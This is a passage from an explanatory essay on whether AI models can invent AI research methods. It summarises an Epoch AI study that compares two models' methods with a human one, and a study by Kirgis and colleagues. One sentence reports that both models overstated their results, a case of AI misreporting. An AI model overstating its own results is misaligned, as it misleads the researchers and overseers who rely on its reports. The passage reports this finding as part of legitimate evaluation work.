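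Inventing something new is a harder test, because the system can't rely on a known solution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method raised a test score from 50 to 70, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would raise it to 53 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.4. Both models also overstated their results.

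Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. They already had information about the human method, so their results don't show how well they would have done without it. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues had also found a gap between technical skill and research ability. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

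Epoch AI set the models a very high standard by comparing them with a human method that had succeeded. Nobody knows how many other researchers had tried to find something like it and failed. Most people, including most AI researchers, would probably have done no better than the models from the same starting point. The test shows that these models fell well short of the best human work on one problem, but the generality claim requires a machine to match people in general, not the most successful researchers in every field.
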